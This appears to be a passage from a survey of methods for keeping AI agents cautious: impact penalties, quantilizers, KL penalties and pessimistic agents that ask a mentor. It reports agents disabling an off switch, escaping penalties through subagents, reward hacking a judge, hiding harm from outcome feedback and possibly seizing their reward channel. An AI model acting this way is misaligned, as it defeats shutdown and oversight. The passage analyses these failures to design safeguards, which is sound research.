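Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 20 to an agent that does nothing. An action would change these values to 4 and 23. The changes are 6 and 3, which add up to 9, and the values under inaction add up to 30, so the penalty is 9/30 = 0.3. If the action earns a reward of 1 and λ is 2, the agent nets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and takes the action. If λ is 4, it would net 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 it nets by doing nothing, so it does nothing.

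The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything people want. Spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. So an agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may also stay able to pursue the right one once the designers correct their mistake. Turner and colleagues chose the goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one grid world. If this works generally, neither the overseer nor the agent needs to know which effects are bad.

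The method penalises gains in ability, such as the rise from 20 to 23, because an agent that is about to be shut down can increase its ability to do almost anything by disabling the off switch. A penalty for losses alone would permit this. In the numerical example, that penalty would be only 6/30 = 0.2, so at λ = 4 the action would net 0.2 and the agent would take it. In the grid worlds, an agent penalised only for losses did disable the switch. An agent using the full method left the switch alone when it could simulate several steps ahead, and it passed all five of the tests that Turner and colleagues set. However, the full method also penalises the agent for useful improvements.

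### Evading the penalty through other machines

Another weakness of AUP is that it measures only what the agent itself can do. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, considers an agent that creates a subagent, a second machine that acts for it. If the agent doesn't control the subagent, the agent's own abilities may hardly change while the subagent becomes very powerful and carries out the agent's task. The agent could achieve much the same by persuading a person to act for it.

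Naiff and Goel explain that this gets around a limit on gaining ability but not a limit on losing it. That is only partly reassuring for relative reachability, which penalises losses, because a powerful enough agent could do drastic things and still keep nearly all of its own options open.

One reply is to measure changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's abilities. If the baseline is a world without the AI, whatever the subagent does counts as an effect of the AI that built it. Armstrong and Levinstein take this approach with their billions of variables. But several AIs could each stay within their limits and still have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein would make each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they describe this as a patch for one particular problem.

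*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) offers another reply, which is to measure people's abilities. It combines ideas from relative reachability and AUP, but applies them to the goals humans can attain. A subagent that took away people's options would then count against the AI, provided the AI could predict that loss.

### The SafeLife experiments

The first tests of AUP used grid worlds with a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a much larger setting, based on Conway's Game of Life. There, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around, creates or destroys cells, and is scored separately on its task and its side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents did well at the tasks but caused large side effects.

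Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in this world. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on green cells, which stood for fragile things an agent should leave alone. The side-effect score compared where the green cells were at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

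This time there was only one auxiliary goal, and a program generated it. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected what it saw. They trained a network to compress each view into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. They trained another network for a million steps to learn how much of this reward the agent could obtain. The agent then spent 3.9 million steps learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The researchers compared it with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

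| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

On two of these tasks, the AUP penalty improved performance, perhaps because it happened to guide the agent's learning. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects would necessarily reduce performance. Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In tasks where nothing changed by itself, this penalty generally prevented at least as much damage as AUP, but the agent earned less reward. In tasks where other cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

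These results were encouraging for 2020, but the experiments were small. Each AUP run took about eight hours on a graphics processor, and the main tests used the levels the agents had trained on. In separate tests, training on more levels tended to increase the side effects, though they stayed below those of the ordinary agent. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not help as it had in the grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

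### How strong the penalty should be

A designer could start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weaken it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe and useful setting in between. The designer might reduce the penalty's weight, μ, a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might take the AI straight from inactivity to a dangerous plan. Naiff and Goel add that the designer might not notice the danger, because the AI could know of long-term effects that people cannot foresee. In that case, the penalty's safety would still depend on the overseer's understanding.

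Some useful work also requires a large impact. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would not deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving the job to two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates one coordinate for aiming a laser and Bob calculates the other. Each evaluates its actions only for the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate has almost no impact. Both therefore supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the other is on. The designers must also know which large effect they want, though that is probably easier to describe than every effect they don't want.

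*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's objectives instead of weighing impact against the task. A version of AUP is one of the objectives ranked above the task. The agent considers the task only when choosing between options that are equally good on every higher objective, so the task can never outweigh caution, but there may be few such options to choose between.

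Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the agent's record set the strength of the penalty. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the form of AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with several overseers. These can be smaller AI models or anything else that gives an action a numerical score. If qᵢ(a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a, and a₀ is a baseline action that the designer considers safe, the penalty is

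Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the largest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is its own rating of the action. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ, from 0 for a harmless action to 1, and adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless decisions therefore cancel one violation. If violations make up more than a tenth of decisions, λ keeps rising until the agent always chooses the baseline action.

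This leads to a guarantee that earlier impact penalties lacked. After T decisions,

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the value at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1 in the example above, the bound is 21% after 100 decisions and about 10.1% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

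The proof assumes that the baseline action is always harmless and that Δ is greater than zero for every other action. The second assumption requires at least one overseer to score each of those actions differently from the baseline, but the overseers can disagree about whether an action is good or not understand it at all. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the baseline, it receives no penalty, however large λ is.

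Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that tracks ethical violations such as stealing and deception. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the available actions. Five overseers used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each looked for a different kind of wrongdoing. Further calls to Sonnet counted the violations. The baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as a loss. These are the averages for one of the games, over ten runs of 100 decisions:

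| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At a target of 0.10, the method roughly halved the violations and reduced the reward by about 9%. The slightly higher reward at 0.15 means little, because the runs varied by much more than that. Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play often coincides with high reward in this game, so the loss of reward could be greater elsewhere.

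A long-run average gives little protection against a single disaster, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The largest possible loss is 1, so with the settings above a decision that killed thousands of people would raise λ by 0.09, and only after the deaths. Above all, the controller relies on outcome feedback, so λ responds only to harm that someone detects. When a violation goes unnoticed, the system records a harmless decision and relaxes the penalty, so an agent that hides its harm well will gradually receive more freedom.

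### Which changes matter

Every impact penalty requires someone to decide which changes count, and this can't be determined from physics alone. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

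Lindner and colleagues give a more practical example. An AI runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its output, with a penalty for the total mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the same product, and the AI chooses the one with the least waste. That waste is mostly toxic, whereas another reaction would have produced a larger mass of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one allows the toxic reaction.

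The obvious remedy is to give more weight to the changes that people care about, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning these weights from human feedback. But someone must then tell the AI what is valuable, which is some of the work that impact penalties were meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel argue that the remaining work is easier, because people who disagree about whether a change is good can often agree that it is large. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was impactful. A cautious designer could count any change that anybody considers important, and counting too many would mostly make the AI less capable. Rough indicators can also help. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so many other things that it makes a good warning sign.

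For present-day agents, some researchers list what counts as a side effect. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts only changes to external things that a contract designates, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and security permissions. This can include sending an email but not the agent's internal reasoning.

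Even a penalty for one known harm may not remove it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty for this harm reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%.

The Washington water engineers had lead on their list. Suppose instead that an AI had proposed the switch to chloramine under an impact penalty whose list included germs and chlorine by-products but not lead. The penalty would have applied to the fall in by-products, which people wanted, but not to the rise in lead.

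An AI that didn't know about the lead dioxide in the pipes would have predicted no unusual change in the water's lead level, so adding lead to a list of a billion variables would not have helped. It also would not have predicted unusual changes in variables that might have revealed the lead indirectly, such as children's blood tests or sales of bottled water. AUP might have missed the danger even if the AI had known about it, because an agent that runs a waterworks can pursue most arbitrary goals just as well with lead in the water.

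The penalty would have worked best if lead had been on the list and the AI had known what chloramine would do to the pipes. The penalty would then have counted the rise in lead against the switch, even though the engineers had never heard of the mechanism. The AI would also have had a reason to propose adding orthophosphate from the start, because that would have kept lead closer to its baseline.

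## Choosing among actions that people would ordinarily take

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which chooses partly at random among the actions that people would ordinarily take. It can favour better actions only to a fixed degree, which limits how much more harm it can do than the people it imitates. Unlike an impact penalty, this method does not need anyone to decide which changes count.

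### How a quantilizer works

The designer starts with a base distribution, which describes how often a trusted source, usually people, would take each possible action. The agent ranks these actions by the score it expects from each. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution and picks from it at random, so if people take one of the kept actions twice as often as another, the agent is also twice as likely to pick it. With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the top tenth. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that anyone might take.

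MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI with the goal of curing cancer. An agent that maximises its score might lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. Hardly any doctor would do this, so the plan has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and a quantilizer is very unlikely to pick it.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q, then scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The scaling multiplies them by 1/q, so for every action

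Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose that 1 base action in 100,000 does 1,000 units of harm and the others do none. The expected harm of acting as people do is 1,000/100,000, or 0.01. At q = 0.1, the probability of the harmful action is at most 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is at most 0.1. If the harmful action had the highest score, a maximiser would take it every time and do 1,000 units of harm.

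The method also helps in the earlier example, where the overseer missed five flawed options among 1,000 ways to do a job. A maximiser might pick one of those five nearly every time. If people would choose each option equally often, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the best 100, so it picks a flawed one at most 5% of the time.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher score with the same guarantee. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as people do, and all of the harm came from that action, the agent would exceed the limit. A designer who doesn't know which actions are harmful must therefore cap the probability of each action a at D(a)/q. An agent gets the highest score under these caps by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

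A smaller q improves performance but loosens the bound. The table continues the example above, assuming that the scores of people's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Average score | Expected harm at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 10 |

Here a designer has little reason to set q below 0.1. But humans very rarely succeed at many of the tasks they most want an advanced AI to do. If one human attempt in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving it. Giving it an even chance would require a q of two in a million, and the bound would then allow 500,000 times as much harm as people do.

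### What the bound leaves out

The derivation counts harms separately from benefits, which matters when ordinary actions have large effects of both kinds. Suppose half of people's actions do 1,000 units of good that the score does not measure, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. These effects average to zero. But if the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that knowing the average effect of people's actions is enough for a guarantee only if the unmeasured benefits have an upper limit. Without such a limit, simply imitating people is the only strategy with any guarantee.

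Carey also tested quantilization in three games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Each game had a score that an agent could exploit. In one, a car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, and a maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In a pinball game, another maximiser kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers. Judged by what the designer wanted, quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in a game about a hopping robot. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

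The bound also weakens over many decisions. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as it is among people, and a particular sequence of ten can become 10 billion times as likely. If each decision does its own separate damage, the total is still at most ten times the human total, but it can be far higher if the harm comes from a combination of actions.

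Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each choice as a 0 or a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. People buy and sell about equally often, so either choice is ordinary. But an agent with q = 0.5 can make each choice freely, so it could write any program of that length, including a dangerous AI.

The agent could instead quantilize whole plans, picking from the best tenth of the action sequences that people would carry out. The factor of ten then applies to the plan as a whole, but the agent loses most of the improvement. Suppose a job has 100 unrelated steps, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. People average 50 points. An agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 averages 95, while one that quantilizes whole plans averages about 55, because almost nobody does well on all 100 steps.

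### Best-of-n sampling

Developers already use a close relative of quantilization called best-of-n sampling, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes. A program draws n responses from a language model, scores them with a reward model (a network that predicts how good people would find each response), and returns the highest-scoring one. The program can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so the chance of returning any given response is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

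This quantifies Christiano's worry about powerful searches. Choosing the best of ten ideas can make a rare hidden flaw at most ten times as likely, but with a million ideas the increase can be millionfold.

As n grows, the selected responses often get better and then worse. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that under common conditions the true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. In one experiment they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of responses. With 50 draws, the selected response comes from this 5% about 92% of the time. From about 50 draws on, a softer selection rule, which sometimes returns a lower-scoring response, earned 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Setting the rule correctly requires knowing the true quality of a sample of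 responses, so somebody must be able to judge them.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on three sets of reasoning problems, using a small language model and up to 512 draws. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical responses, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that a response was unfamiliar.

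| Problems | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 512 with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

At n = 512, the bound allows wrong answers to become 512 times as common. The model already gave wrong answers far more often than 1 time in 512, so the bound allows every answer to be wrong. Quantilization protects people only from harms that are rarer than q in the base distribution.

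Yu and colleagues got their best result on BigBench-Hard, 22.1% at n = 512, by ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar response. When a reward model is bad enough, choosing an ordinary response can work better than choosing a highly rated one.

Best-of-n is practical only while n is fairly small, since a q of one in a billion would take about a billion draws. Training an agent to be a quantilizer directly could avoid drawing so many samples, but how to do that is an open problem, according to a reply in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation.

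### Penalties for straying from the starting model

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually its own starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π(a) is the probability of action a under the new model and b(a) its probability under the reference model, the divergence is

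KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / b(a))

Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this quantity, where β sets how heavily straying from the reference model is penalised. In the ideal solution, π(a) is proportional to b(a) · exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the reward for action a. A higher reward raises an action's probability, but an action the reference model would never take still has a probability of zero.

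A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is always small, at most the natural logarithm of 1/q, which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. But keeping the divergence small does not by itself give the same protection as a quantilizer, because it limits only an average. In the earlier example, people take the harmful action once in 100,000 times. An agent limited to a divergence of 2.3 nats could take it about a quarter of the time if it otherwise behaved normally. Its expected harm would be about 250 units, compared with at most 0.1 for the quantilizer.

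The value of a KL penalty depends on how easily the model can exploit its judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school mathematics. When another language model judged the answers, a model that began with 37.5% accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In similar training without a penalty, a model filled its answers with needless brackets and formatting tags, which raised the score the judge gave them. When a fixed program checked the answers instead, a smaller model reached 52.1% without the penalty and only 44.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with such automatic checks.

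Even with an automatic check, a model can learn tricks that work only on its training problems. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a mathematics model just before further training began to lower its results on new competition problems, and continued the training with penalties of different strengths (β). Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 prevented both decline and improvement. They explain that the penalty discourages actions that are rare under the reference model but does little to stop a model from abandoning its other good methods. A model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts that the reference model occasionally used.

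*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far training can move the model, which reduces the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

### When a model stands in for people

So far we have assumed that the base distribution is known. In practice, nobody knows everything people would do in every situation, so developers use a model that predicts human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can undo the protection.

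A careful predictor of a trusted person's actions gives a small probability to actions it cannot rule out, which may include some the person would never take. An agent can take such an action while staying close to the predictor, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Let U be the agent's scoring function and E an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, the agent has a strategy that comes as close as it likes to the highest possible score, and the strategy's divergence from the predictor, in bits, is less than

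K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies a given object. The number s combines the agent's target score with the probability the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant.

For every hypothesis about people, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that people will maximise U. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first's weight (2²⁰ is roughly a million). No evidence from before E can lower that share, because the two predictions are identical until then. The predictor therefore still gives the switch to maximising U a chance of about one in a million, and an agent with a lifetime divergence limit of 20 bits can make the switch with certainty. The switch counts towards the limit only once, so the agent can then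 maximise U indefinitely.

More training data barely helps. As the record of human behaviour grows, the simplest unprecedented event still to come gets more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A quantilizer does better here. With q = 0.1, applied to the agent's whole lifetime of behaviour, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million switch to at most one in 100,000. But its guarantee now limits harm to a multiple of what the predictor would cause, and the predictor may cause more harm than people would.

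To look for the effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the agent's reference model. The agent earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive in tone, and it could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents, acting as teachers, learned to say nothing. A silent teacher usually got an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Many empty replies fit into one conversation. Starting this pattern used up most of the limit, but continuing it used very little, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to further silence once a conversation is silent. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched to single spacing to fit in more replies. Another language model compared the transcripts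 and rated Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from that of real people than from that of the model of them.

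The experiment supports only part of the theory. The strategies in the proof are simple because they maximise reward, but silence is simple for a different reason. The ideal predictor also cannot run on a real computer. The theorem is still a warning, because predictive models come closer to the case it covers as they get better at accounting for possibilities they cannot rule out. Cohen and colleagues would replace the predictor with a pessimistic one that asks a person for help when it is unsure, though in 2024 they had no practical way to build it.

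### Ordinary actions and understood actions

Quantilization makes the overseer's rule definite by replacing "understood" with "ordinary". Actions count as likely or unlikely based on what people usually do, and nobody has to explain the actions. The bound covers unknown harms as well as known ones, which answers Christiano's basic objection.

But people ordinarily take some actions whose effects they don't understand. Chloramine was an ordinary choice, so a quantilizer that imitated water engineers could easily have recommended the switch in Washington. Its bound would still have held, but that would have been little reassurance, because the bound only limits expected harm to a multiple of the harm such engineers cause themselves.

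The cap applies equally to good ideas. Any water engineer could have understood a proposal to test the new water on old lead pipes first. If only 1 engineer in 10,000 would have made that proposal, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would make it at most 1 time in 1,000. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that methods that keep a model's whole range of responses close to its starting point are overly conservative because they treat all unusual responses alike.

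The best defence of ordinary actions is that people have taken them many times, and if the results had often been terrible, somebody would probably have noticed and stopped. Carey formalises a version of this argument by assuming that a teacher's own behaviour adequately demonstrates anything the teacher's instructions leave out. For example, someone who forgets to tell a robot not to step on the cat can still show it what to do by walking around the cat.

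The track record also partly answers the complaint that "well it worked, didn't it?" is a poor reason to trust an AI, because the people who built the record were not searching through millions of options for ones that only looked successful. An agent that knows which ordinary actions will go wrong today can still choose them more often than people would, but at most 1/q times as often.

The record is less useful for judging rarer harms. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 ordinary action in 100,000 causes a disaster, an overseer needs a record of about 300,000 actions without a disaster. Even then, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, which is far too often for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. The record also includes only the harms that people noticed and traced to their cause.

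An action can also stop being ordinary when an AI takes it. One trader who sells a share does no damage, but thousands of copies of the same agent may all sell at the same moment, and past sales by traders who decided separately are a poor guide to the effects. In a situation that nobody has faced before, there is no record of what people did to rely on.

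## Agents that stop and ask in unfamiliar cases

When an agent meets a situation that nobody has faced before, it could stop and ask a person, usually called the mentor, what to do. These proposals share a conservative decision rule, under which the agent takes an action only if it looks acceptable on every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, and otherwise lets the mentor decide.

### The pessimistic agent

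Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turned this rule into a precise but idealised design. Their agent has a list of world models, which can be infinite. Each model is a complete hypothesis about the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. The agent weights each model by the probability it assigns to that model being true, and updates the weights as evidence comes in.

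At every step the agent goes down the list from the most probable model until the weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. It ignores the remaining models. Among all possible plans π, it then chooses the one with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over ν of V(π, ν) ]

Here ν runs over the models it kept, and V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of plan π if model ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

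Suppose the agent can use a new method or its usual one, and has three models of what will happen.

| | Model A (60%) | Model B (37%) | Model C (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Usual method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An ordinary agent would average over the models and choose the new method, which scores 0.87 against 0.6 for the usual one. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would also choose the new method, because models A and B cover 97% of its belief. With β = 0.98, it must also consider model C, which lowers the new method's worst case to 0, so it keeps to the usual method.

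If every plan has a worst-case value of 0, the agent always asks the mentor to choose the next action. Otherwise, it picks one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor. The agent therefore tends to ask when the mentor might know a much better option. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

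The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one toy example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that this extends to realistic tasks. An agent that is 99% pessimistic can exploit any pattern that its observations make 99% certain, and they suspect that people very often overlook such patterns.

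Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose people type in the reward at a keyboard. The agent could model the reward as whatever number someone enters or as how satisfied those people are. Both models fit the evidence, so an ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent would expect little reward from this, because the people would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as a motivation for their design and do not claim to have proved it.

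### Events that have never happened

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the weight the agent gave the true model at the start. The number c comes from a "twin" of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the twin's weight divided by the true model's weight. No evidence can change c before E happens, because the two models agree until then. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent then prefers some other action or asks the mentor.

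Cohen and colleagues' argument about KL penalties relied on a similar untestable hypothesis, but that one gave the agent a way around its limit. Here the hypothesis predicts disaster, so the agent avoids the event.

This protection can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the twin is a million times less probable than the true model, and w is one in a thousand. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent would have to consider models that cover 99.999999999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could first act alone until the true model has most of the weight. The models would then need to cover about 99.999999%. At β = 0.99, the level in their informal argument about capability, the bound here is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

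The proof also assumes that the true model is on the agent's list. If it is not, even the worst case the agent considers may be too optimistic. The assumption is fairly safe if the list includes every hypothesis a computer program can express, but then no real computer could do the calculation. A shorter list makes the calculation easier but is more likely to leave out the true model.

Finally, the result covers only the first occurrence of E. If the mentor causes E once and the rewards continue, the agent discards the twin because its prediction was false. The agent may then cause E itself.

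### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design that produces similar caution. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, trying something new can gain it little and could lose it a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger a takeover. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

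The agent will never be the first to cause E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the agent hands over control for safety reasons. The expected number of times is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is larger the more the agent cares about distant rewards. This limit does not grow however long the agent runs, but it can be enormous. Take an event that a 20-bit program can recognise, and ignore C, so that L is about a million. If γ is 0.99 and the true model starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about seven billion.

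The handcuffs apply to good new events as well as bad ones. The agent cannot achieve a result that requires superhuman performance no mentor could match. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

A separate system could apply worst-case reasoning to the actions another agent proposes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail without goals of its own, which estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a level people have chosen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) describes the mathematics using a set of theories, each of which gives an estimate of the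 risk. If 99 theories put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, the average is 0.3%, but a cautious guardrail would use the 20%. The true risk cannot be higher than the highest estimate, provided that the true theory is in the set.

### Bounds on mistakes and questions

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try everything and see what works. This fails if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent has two untested actions, and one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which from what it has seen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore lets the agent consult a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation.

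In this setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent never learns these probabilities, and its only feedback is the mentor's answers. Its score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole life, which is the product of the probabilities for each action. Even an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

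The agent needs some way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. For any two situations x and x′, they assume

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

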